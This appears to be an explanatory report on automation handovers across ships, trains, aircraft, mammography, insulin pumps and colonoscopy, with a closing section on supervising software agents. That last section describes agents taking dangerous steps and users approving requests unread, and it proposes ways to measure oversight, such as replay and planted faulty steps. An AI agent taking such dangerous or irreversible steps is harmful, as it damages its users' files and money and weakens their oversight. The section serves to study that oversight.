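A longer warning would give the officer more time to think, but traffic predictions are less accurate further ahead, so the system would raise more false alarms. The short warning would be harder to use if one operator were watching several ships. If two ships raised alerts within the same two minutes, one might carry out its plan before anyone had looked at it. The shore centre would need enough staff to handle overlapping alerts as well as an average hour.

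### Testing the collision-avoidance software

Better software would leave the officer with fewer bad plans to catch. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, tested how a collision-avoidance program copes with inaccurate information. Most of them work for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships. They simulated a ship meeting another vessel and added random errors to the position its sensors reported. They ran the encounter 1,000 times for each size of error and measured how close the ships came.

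With perfect information, the ships passed 358 metres apart on average when their courses crossed, and 374 metres apart when they met head-on. Typical position errors of 8 metres or more reduced the average distance in the crossing to about 330 metres. In the head-on meeting, errors above 15 metres reduced it only to about 365 metres. A sensor that is accurate enough for a head-on meeting may therefore not be accurate enough for a crossing.

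Once somebody has decided how close two ships may pass, engineers can use the simulations to work out how accurate the sensors have to be. Whoever sets that distance should not rely on the average, because a program that usually passes at 340 metres but passes at 20 metres once in 1,000 encounters has a serious fault that barely changes its average.

The program also changed course too often. The international collision regulations call for few, clear manoeuvres, so that other crews can tell what a ship will do. In the crossing, the simulated ship made about seven turns of more than 10 degrees even with perfect information, and more when the errors grew. Løvoll and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the program they chose. A ship that keeps turning would confuse the officers on other vessels, and probably its own supervisor.

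The simulated sea was calm and open, with no risk of running aground, and the errors were not based on measurements of real sensors. Løvoll and colleagues reasonably regard the work as a demonstration of a method. They argue that shipping depends on simulation even more than road transport does, because there are few autonomous ships and builders often design each one for a particular job, so miles sailed by one vessel are weak evidence about another.

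In December 2024, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. Løvoll and colleagues summarise the IMO's position as requiring a system to perform at least as well as human operators. Neither the Norwegian experiment nor the DNV simulations compared a system with officers steering the same encounters by hand. The real traffic behind the Norwegian encounters is a starting point for that comparison, but in several of them the crews had departed from the collision regulations, so a system that matched what they did would also break the rules.

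Wind and current keep moving a ship after its engines stop. Out at sea it may drift for hours without harm, while in a narrow fjord it may have only minutes before it reaches the shore or another vessel's path. Its safe state may therefore be an anchorage, a position it can hold with its thrusters or a stretch of open water, and the software has to determine which of these the ship can still reach.

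### The three trades compared

The times in the table are examples from the studies and calculations above, not limits that apply to every emergency.

| Trade | Time to act | Safe state | Operator training | Simulator evidence about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | 15 to 30 seconds to put on a mask after a sudden loss of pressure; up to 35 minutes for a woken pilot to recover fully | None in the air; a landing at a suitable airport | Licence, training on the aircraft type and regular checks in a simulator | Five crews with real sleep; further crews with harder failures but no sleep |
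| Train driver | Seconds for an obstacle; longer for a slow loss of brake pressure | Usually a stop on protected track | Training in the rules, the train and the route | Twelve students, with no professional drivers |
| Ship's officer | One to two minutes after an alert in the Norwegian experiment | Open water, an anchorage or a held position, if the ship can reach one | Certificate of competence and time at sea | Seven officers, each with one ship |

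## Medical work, where randomised trials are possible

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires matching roads, hours and reporting habits, and a critic can always name another difference. Medical researchers can avoid most of this problem by randomly assigning patients to the old or new arrangement. With thousands of patients, the two groups will be closely alike in age, health and things nobody thought to measure. The patients who get the old arrangement then provide a human benchmark from the same clinics in the same months.

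### One reader instead of two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could take over part of the second reader's work. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and the cancers found at screening.

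The trial randomised 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Women learned about the trial from their invitation letters, and 172 declined to take part. After each examination, a computer randomly assigned the images to one of two groups. Neither the woman nor the person who took the images knew the assignment, but the radiologists did.

In the control group, two radiologists read each examination as usual. In the other group, the software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations scored 8 or higher. Radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning on the marks, but they could see the score from the start, and a low one may have made some of them less watchful.

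If exactly a tenth of examinations get a second reading, the average is 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction was 44.2%.

A year later, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result, which concerns interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers between two screenings, or within two years of the last one, after screening has found nothing. The table combines results from both papers, with the numbers of false alarms and interval cancers calculated from the published figures.

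| | With software | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with the software found 29% more cancers than those without it and raised almost the same number of false alarms. Some cancers grow so slowly that treatment does more harm than the disease, so finding more is not always better. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and the low-grade, non-invasive kind that is least likely to be dangerous did not increase.

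Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are screening's closest equivalent to a missed failure, though some grow so fast that there was nothing to see at the earlier screening. Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the 76 would therefore probably have been found at the next screening instead, and some might never have caused illness. Earlier treatment may still help the women whose cancers would have been found at the next screening, but the trial has not shown that it saves lives.

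### How much worse is acceptable

Even a large trial can miss a small difference by chance, so before they see the results, researchers set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of safety they will accept. The new arrangement passes if the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the safe side of the margin.

The MASAI margin was 20%, so the upper end of the interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88. The interval follows from the numbers of cancers:

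standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15

95% interval = 0.88 × e^(±1.96 × 0.15) = 0.65 to 1.18

The upper end of the confidence interval is below 1.20, so the new arrangement passed. The margin allowed about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, and the results make an increase of more than about 32 unlikely. The trial did not show that the software reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes 1.

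The software passed narrowly. By the same calculation, two more interval cancers in its group would have pushed the upper end past 1.20. The trial was also small for its purpose, despite its 100,000 women. If the software had made no difference, with about 93 interval cancers in each group, it would have had only a 24% chance of passing. An 80% chance would have required about 270,000 women in each group. Failing would therefore have been weak evidence that the software was dangerous.

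The 20% margin reflects a judgement about how much loss of safety is acceptable. The same results would have failed with a 10% margin. A health service that is short of radiologists may reasonably accept a wider margin than one that only wants to save money. If a hospital tests each new version of the software against the last one with a 20% margin, three versions could pass in turn while interval cancers rose by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). The hospital should therefore test later versions against the original benchmark or use a much narrower margin.

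The result applies to one version of one program, used with one make of mammography machine. Most of the 16 radiologists were also very experienced, and 11 of them read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

### When the software hands the work back

In 342 examinations, about one in 155, the software failed to analyse the images, so two readers assessed them as usual. Hernström and colleagues still counted these women in the software group. This is the right choice for judging the whole arrangement, because such failures will also happen in routine care.

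This handover is easy because images can be read later, but it requires enough staff. In the trial, the control group needed about 80% more readings per woman than the software group, so a clinic that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would quickly fall behind if the software were down for a week.

Handing control back to the patient is harder with automated insulin delivery. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin day and night, and both too much and too little can be dangerous. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts the flow from a pump. If the sensor loses its signal or its readings become unreliable, the program stops adjusting the flow. The pump typically returns to a preset background rate and alerts the patient, who then has to check their glucose and decide on any correction. The preset rate gives the patient some time to do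 this, but it can't adjust for a meal, exercise or an infection.

If the tube is blocked or dislodged, the pump can record insulin as delivered when none reaches the body. Glucose rises, the program increases the dose, and the patient can become seriously ill within hours. The patient has to notice that the insulin isn't working, often after months in which the system controlled glucose well.

In randomised trials, automated insulin pumps have generally kept glucose in the target range for more of the day than pumps that patients adjust themselves. A fair trial has to include the hours when the automation was off. Suppose the automation runs 90% of the time and keeps glucose in range for 75% of those hours, while patients keep it in range for only 50% of the remaining hours. The overall figure to compare with the control group is 72.5%.

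If the control group manages 62%, the automated arrangement is better overall, even though its patients do worse than the control group when they have to take over. Those patients may have lost skill, but sensors may also fail at difficult moments, and some patients switch the automation off because their glucose is already out of control. To isolate the effect of lost skill, researchers would have to switch the automation off at random times, under supervision, and compare those hours with the same hours in the control group. They should also report how often control returns to the patient, why, and how long it takes to restart the automation.

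### Skill loss among Polish endoscopists

Bainbridge expected skills to fade when a machine does the work. The most discussed medical evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

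*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study looked only at examinations done without it, and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

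| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without software fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

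The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, so something else may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. The reason for the examination is harder to adjust for, because the researchers did not know it for 37% of patients.

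A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

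The rate with the software on supports this doubt. It was also below the 28.4% recorded before the software arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, and the software helped as much as its makers hope, the rate with the software on should have been higher than before. A change in patients or workload could explain why both later rates were lower, but so could doctors relying on the software even when it was on, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

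Rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest. Budzyń and colleagues say this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it explains the overall fall only if the overall rate in the first period was unusually high.

Three months is also a short time for experts to forget how to recognise an adenoma. If the software did cause the fall, a change in attention or motivation seems a more likely explanation than a loss of knowledge, and might be easier to reverse. In a reply published with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials.

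If the effect is real, it also weakens some randomised trials. In the later months, the software appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but this was still 3 points lower than before the software arrived. A trial in which the same doctors treat both groups measures only the apparent gain. MASAI has this weakness too, because its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. If using the software had made them less careful without it, screening in the control group would have been worse than ordinary Swedish screening. There is no evidence that this happened, but randomising patients cannot rule it out. Researchers could avoid the problem by randomising whole clinics.

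### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the corresponding figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill.

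The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any temporary effect could have worn off in Norway. The Norwegian study also doesn't rule out a real loss, since its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had up to two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden some loss.

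Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unaided detection over three years at one Japanese centre. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but pointed out that the team included developers of the software.

A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors in the Japanese study had found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software as with it, and had also found more of the larger adenomas without it. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Since the patients were matched rather than randomised, those examined without the software may have had more cancer. But the objection shows why a study of skill should count dangerous growths separately. In Poland, the number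 of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

### Measuring a fallback that fades

A department's unaided skill can decline as its staff change, even if no individual doctor loses any skill. Suppose 7% of the doctors leave each year, and their replacements train only with the software. After ten years, about half the department has never worked without it. If the software seldom fails, the loss can go unnoticed for years. The Polish study included only experienced doctors, so it provides no evidence on this.

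How much a loss of skill matters depends on how often people still need the skill. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before the software arrives, in 32% with it, and in 22% when it is off and they are out of practice. The average stays above 28% as long as the software is working in more than 60% of examinations, but patients examined while it is off are worse off than before it arrived. In colonoscopy the loss means a few missed adenomas, whereas a patient whose insulin pump fails may need to manage their insulin by hand that same night.

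Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without the software and schedule regular practice with it switched off. A single average would hide the decline in unaided performance, because the software compensates for that decline until the software fails.

Such checks need many examinations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital needs about 810 examinations before and 810 after. For a fall to 26%, it needs about 7,700 in each period. One doctor's results are too few to show anything but a large loss. Okumura and colleagues used a running total, called a cumulative sum, to look for changes over time. In a simple version, with an expected rate of 28%, each examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.72 and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.28. The total stays near zero if a doctor's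 rate remains at 28%, and drops by about 6 points per 100 examinations if the rate falls to 22%.

The hospital also needs a comparison group that doesn't use the software. If detection falls from 28% to 22% in clinics with the software and from 28% to 25% in clinics without it, only 3 of the 6 points can be due to the software. If the hospital assigned the clinics at random and measured detection again after six months, a year and three years, it would see whether the loss keeps growing.

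If the software improves detection, doctors will miss more adenomas when they practise without it. Suppose it raises the detection rate by 3 percentage points, and a clinic that does 1,000 colonoscopies a year switches it off for 100 of them. About three more patients a year would then go home with an undetected adenoma. The clinic could reduce that number by testing doctors partly on recorded examinations with known findings, but these test only whether doctors recognise an adenoma on the screen, not whether they move the camera carefully enough to find it.

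## Carrying evidence from one sector to another

Car researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking back control, whereas the Norwegian ship experiment tested seven officers. It can be reasonable for a regulator approving a shore control centre to fill this gap with evidence from cars, but a result such as drivers' average takeover time of 2.72 seconds may not hold where the tasks, warnings and deadlines are different.

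### A procedure for borrowing evidence

The first step is to write down the mechanism behind the finding in words that make sense in either sector. In the car experiments, drivers with a handheld device took 1.33 seconds longer to resume control, because people whose hands are full have to free them before they can act. A lorry driver holding a phone has the same problem, so the delay should be about as long. A remote helper who already has both hands on a keyboard has no such delay, so the finding does not apply.

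Next, list what could make the effect larger or smaller. The table covers what matters in most handovers.

| What to compare | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Time to harm | A delay of two seconds can be fatal in a car and trivial on a ship |
| Safe state | A slow response does less harm if the machine can stop and wait |
| Alarm or silence | People who respond well to an alarm may still miss a failure that comes without one |
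| Training | Professionals may recognise the failure and have practised the response |
| Frequency of demands | People who act every few minutes stay in practice, while people who act once a year may not |
| Machines per person | A person may be busy with one machine when another needs help |
| Authority to act | A person who needs permission first will act later, or not at all |

Then compare the two settings on each point, and write "unknown" where nobody has measured. The last step is to decide how much carries over:

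- The number carries over if the settings match on everything the mechanism depends on, or if somebody has measured the effect of each difference and can correct for it.
- The direction carries over if the mechanism works in both settings and no difference is likely to cancel or reverse it.
- Otherwise only the hypothesis carries over, which is a good reason to run an experiment but is not evidence for a safety case.

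Reassuring findings require a closer match between sectors than worrying ones do. A shipping company that wrongly assumes its officers miss silent failures as often as drivers do spends money on unnecessary precautions, but if it wrongly assumes they respond as reliably as trained test drivers, ships may collide.

### Two averages within driving

The procedure is useful even when carrying evidence from one group of drivers to another. In 2019, Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed takeovers by test drivers in California's road trials from 2014 to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues, the data cover 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers. They calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds reported in the experimental literature.

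The four manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. A plain average of four figures with that range would be at least 1.40 seconds, so the overall average of 1.14 seconds must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers. The slowest manufacturer supplied at most about 14% of the cases. The gap between the fastest and slowest manufacturers (2.27 seconds) is larger than the gap between the two headline averages (1.58 seconds).

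Liang and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. But the real road can't explain the whole gap, because the Tesla drivers on English motorways took a median of 3.08 seconds. Those drivers were not in a hurry, and the researchers timed them until the car had changed mode. At least four other differences could contribute to the gap.

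A driver's measured reaction time can vary by several seconds depending on how it is defined. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists an experiment in which drivers who had been reading a magazine looked back at the road after 1.3 to 1.4 seconds but took 5.7 to 7.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel. In California's early reports, manufacturers had to give the time a driver took to assume manual control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). The manufacturers supplied these times themselves, and some gave only an upper limit, such as less than a second.

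Google's test drivers had the job of watching the road, while many people in the experiments were reading or using a phone. Eriksson and colleagues report that people driving by hand take about 1 second to respond to a sudden event. The test drivers responded about as fast, averaging 0.84 seconds over 272 failures.

Alertness may not fully explain why Google's drivers responded faster, because owners of partly automated cars are also supposed to watch the road. According to Eriksson and colleagues, drivers using this kind of automation took about 2.1 to 2.5 seconds to respond to a sudden failure, 1.1 to 1.5 seconds longer than manual drivers. Google's professional drivers may have been faster because of their training, because they watched more carefully, or because Google timed them differently.

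In a typical takeover experiment, the driver has to steer around an obstacle or brake for it. Many of the takeovers on the road probably required only keeping the car in its lane, which takes less thought.

An experiment could separate these explanations by putting test drivers and ordinary drivers in the same car on a test track, with half of each group watching the road and half reading. The times below are invented.

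| | Watching the road | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test drivers | 1.1 s | 2.2 s |
| Ordinary drivers | 1.5 s | 2.7 s |

With these results, reading would add 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, and being an ordinary driver would add 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. The researchers would measure the effect of the task by repeating the test with and without an obstacle. They could measure the effect of the definition by timing the existing recordings to the first touch of the wheel and then to the first deliberate steering.

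Until somebody does this, neither average can be used in place of the other. A manufacturer that gave its customers a time budget based on 1.14 seconds would be treating people who are reading as if they were professionals watching the road. It is safe to assume that alertness speeds up responses in both sectors, since people who are already watching have less to do before they can act. The benefit of training is still a hypothesis, because the road data do not separate it from the other differences.

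A result may not even carry over from one speed to another. Favaro and colleagues had 40 people take over from the automation in a driving simulator and steer through an S-bend. At 55 miles per hour, the average maximum drift from the middle of the lane was 3 feet (0.9 metres). At 65 miles per hour, which is 18% faster, it more than doubled to 6.5 feet (2 metres).

### From a car to a ship

Drivers of automated cars generally take longer to resume control when they have more time, because they use it to check their surroundings and prepare. A ship's officer with two minutes to take over might do the same, but the car result alone doesn't show this.

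| | Car with a driver on call | Ship supervised from the shore |
|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | Usually seconds | Often minutes |
| Safe state | Stopped, possibly in a traffic lane | Open water, an anchorage or a held position, if the ship can reach one |
| Alarm or silence | The result applies to takeover requests | Alerts, but also plans that are wrong without an alert |
| Training | Driving licence | Certificate and time at sea, perhaps with little practice at remote control |
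| Frequency of demands | Rare on the road, repeated in experiments | Unknown, and dependent on traffic |
| Machines per person | One | Possibly several |
| Authority to act | The driver can override by steering or braking | Depends on the centre's rules and the data link |

Officers probably also take longer to take over when they have more time, because they too can use it to check the traffic, and nothing in the table is likely to reverse that. The size of the effect does not carry over, because the data from drivers support very different predictions. In the review by Eriksson and Stanton, the mean takeover time rose from 1.14 to 3.04 seconds as the time budget rose from 3 to 7 seconds. If that trend continued in a straight line, an officer with a budget of 120 seconds would take about 57 seconds. But in the experiment with budgets of up to 15 seconds, takeover times levelled off at a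 little over 3 seconds, and if the officer's did the same, the first prediction would be nearly 20 times too high.

Moving the hands back to the controls takes up much of a car driver's takeover time, but it hardly matters when a ship's officer has two minutes to act. The officer needs most of that time to understand which vessels are nearby, where they are going and what the automated ship plans to do. The time to measure is therefore how long the officer takes to understand the situation, which cannot be estimated from how quickly a driver puts down a phone.

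The sum that car researchers use for the time budget (takeover time plus a buffer for the manoeuvre) works at sea too, because it is only arithmetic. Every quantity in it needs a new measurement:

- how long the officer takes to turn to the right ship and understand the traffic, in simple and crowded waters
- how long the ship takes to move clear after a command, at different speeds and loads
- how often officers accept a bad plan or override a good one
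- how often two ships need the same officer at once

Suppose the officer needs 20 seconds to bring up the ship's displays, 60 to understand the traffic and 10 to decide, and the ship then needs three minutes to move clear. The alert has to come at least four and a half minutes before the ships would meet. If they approach head-on at 15 knots each, they are 2.25 nautical miles apart at that point. An officer who is busy with another ship for the first 90 seconds needs six minutes, or 3 nautical miles.

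A driver handles only one car, but an officer may watch several ships at once. If an officer watches six ships, each ship raises one alert an hour at a random time, and each alert takes 90 seconds to handle, an alert has roughly a 12% chance of arriving while the officer is handling another. Alerts would probably overlap more often if the ships were in the same crowded strait.

Studies of driving and shipping have independently found that operators can misjudge their own performance, so this finding depends less on carrying evidence from one sector to the other. In the simulator study by Favaro and colleagues, drivers unintentionally left their lane in 69% of cases, yet 39 of the 40 described their takeover as successful. In the Norwegian experiment, two officers who had come dangerously close to another vessel also thought they had done well. The samples are small and the tasks very different,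 but together they are a good reason to record what the vehicle did instead of relying on what its operator remembers.

### The dispute over a general law

A general law about automation would save much of this work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend one candidate in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. On this view, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes people do worse when it fails.

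Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments. The researchers treated automation as a chain of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or went further along the chain. The researchers ranked the versions tested in each experiment and calculated how closely that ranking matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work people had to resume after the automation broke down.

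The harm seemed to be greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. This is plausible, because people who still choose the action have to keep following the situation. But only nine of the 18 experiments measured how well people recovered from a breakdown, and most of the 18 used students. The researchers also recorded whether each effect was statistically significant, not how large it was, so −0.34 can't be converted into extra seconds or missed failures.

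*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the law with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed their procedures with a computer's help, at different levels of automation. Their awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the law predicts. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

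Jamieson and Skraaning describe related studies in a set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In an earlier experiment, automating procedures made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on how people dealt with failures. In another study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the crews stepped in when something failed. Experts identified 17 moments when a crew had probably lost track of events, but after closer analysis Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

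They also tried to calculate how automated six realistic scenarios were by counting and timing what the automatic devices and the operators did. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. This is a serious problem for a general law, because nobody can apply such a law to a plant without knowing which of two designs is more automated. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question whether such scales help designers at all.

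Wickens and colleagues reply that the 2020 experiment did not test their law. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer that helped the crews kept working. More automated help might well make a plant failure easier to handle. To test the law, the computer itself would have had to break down or recommend a wrong step.

Wickens and colleagues also object that the awareness test asked operators which measurements were important, not what the values were. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They add that eight crews in each condition may be too few to reveal a difference, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance. Operators also reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, as the law predicts, and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.

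Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of this in their slides, where they argued that the awareness test had detected differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment, and that similar methods had revealed expected effects in the same laboratory. After the critique, they maintained that null results can be informative and suspected that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. They later argued that automation in service often goes wrong because of the equipment around it, as when a false sensor reading activated the software in the 737 MAX.

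Wickens and colleagues are right on the main point, that crews whose automation never failed cannot show how people cope when it does. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that a result obtained mostly from students is weak evidence about licensed crews, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces. By the procedure above, only the hypothesis of worse recovery carries over to a nuclear control room. In the locomotive simulator, students responded most slowly on average to instrument panel faults under partial rather than full automation, which is another reason for caution.

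In a better test, licensed crews would use a procedure system that once, without warning, leaves out a necessary step. Half the crews would use a version that only displays the steps, and half a version that also carries them out. If 10% of crews missed the error with the display-only version and 30% with the automated one, about 60 crews per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Few laboratories could recruit 120 licensed crews, so the dispute may last for some time.

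### Software agents

A software agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as finding and fixing a bug in a company's code. The person who set the task may approve certain steps, answer the agent's questions or interrupt it. A log of these events resembles a test car's intervention record, but the two settings differ on nearly every point in the procedure.

An agent can delete a file instantly, or write a faulty line of code that does no harm for months. Stopping it is usually safe if it is working on a copy of the files, but a payment it has already sent may be impossible to recover. Its user may be an expert programmer or unable to read code, and may be running several agents at once. Requests for approval may come many times an hour. This gives users far more practice than the driver of a reliable car gets, but they may start approving requests without reading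 them.

Miss rates and response times from driving therefore cannot be applied to agents. People may also check agents less after a long run of good results, but this is a hypothesis. The arithmetic of intervention counts applies fully, because it does not depend on how people behave. As in the 2026 test of delivery robots, an agent's log would contain fewer interventions if each one lasted longer, for example because users started finishing difficult tasks themselves instead of correcting the agent one step at a time.

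Another problem with counting help is that most help is unrelated to harm. The table describes two invented teams that each give an agent 1,000 tasks.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the agent's questions | 120 | 35 |
| Interruptions because the user wanted something different | 60 | 15 |
| Interruptions that stopped a dangerous step | 20 | 30 |
| **All help** | **200** | **80** |
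| Dangerous steps that a later check would have caught anyway | 14 | 12 |
| **Harms averted by the user** | **6** | **18** |
| Harms that nobody prevented | 4 | 12 |

Team A helped its agent two and a half times as often as Team B but averted only a third as many harms. Team B's users were no better at supervising, since both teams averted 60% of the harms that later checks would not have caught. They averted more harms because their agent made a larger number of dangerous errors. A company that wants to know which arrangement is safer should compare the harms that still occurred, which were 4 for Team A and 12 for Team B.

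Interrupting an agent can also cause harm. If a user stops it halfway through moving customer records, some records may be in the old system, some in the new one and some in neither. A fair count would subtract these harms from the ones that interruptions prevent, just as a count for ships should include the good plans that officers override.

Counterfactual replay, which analysts use for test cars, may work better for agents. An analyst can restore the files to their state just before the interruption and let the agent continue. Because the agent may act differently each time, the analyst should run the replay several times, perhaps ten. If three of the ten runs end in harm, the interruption averted an estimated 0.3 harms. Replaying a traffic conflict requires a model of how other drivers would have reacted, but an agent working alone on a copy of the files has nobody to react to it. If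 the agent was writing to a customer, the analyst would have to guess the customer's reply, which would make the result much less certain.

A company could find out how many dangerous steps users miss by planting steps with known faults among the ones it asks them to approve, as a remote centre can plant recorded scenes among the questions its helpers answer. Replay can't reveal this number. The company would have to run the planted steps on a copy, so that a user who approved one did no damage.
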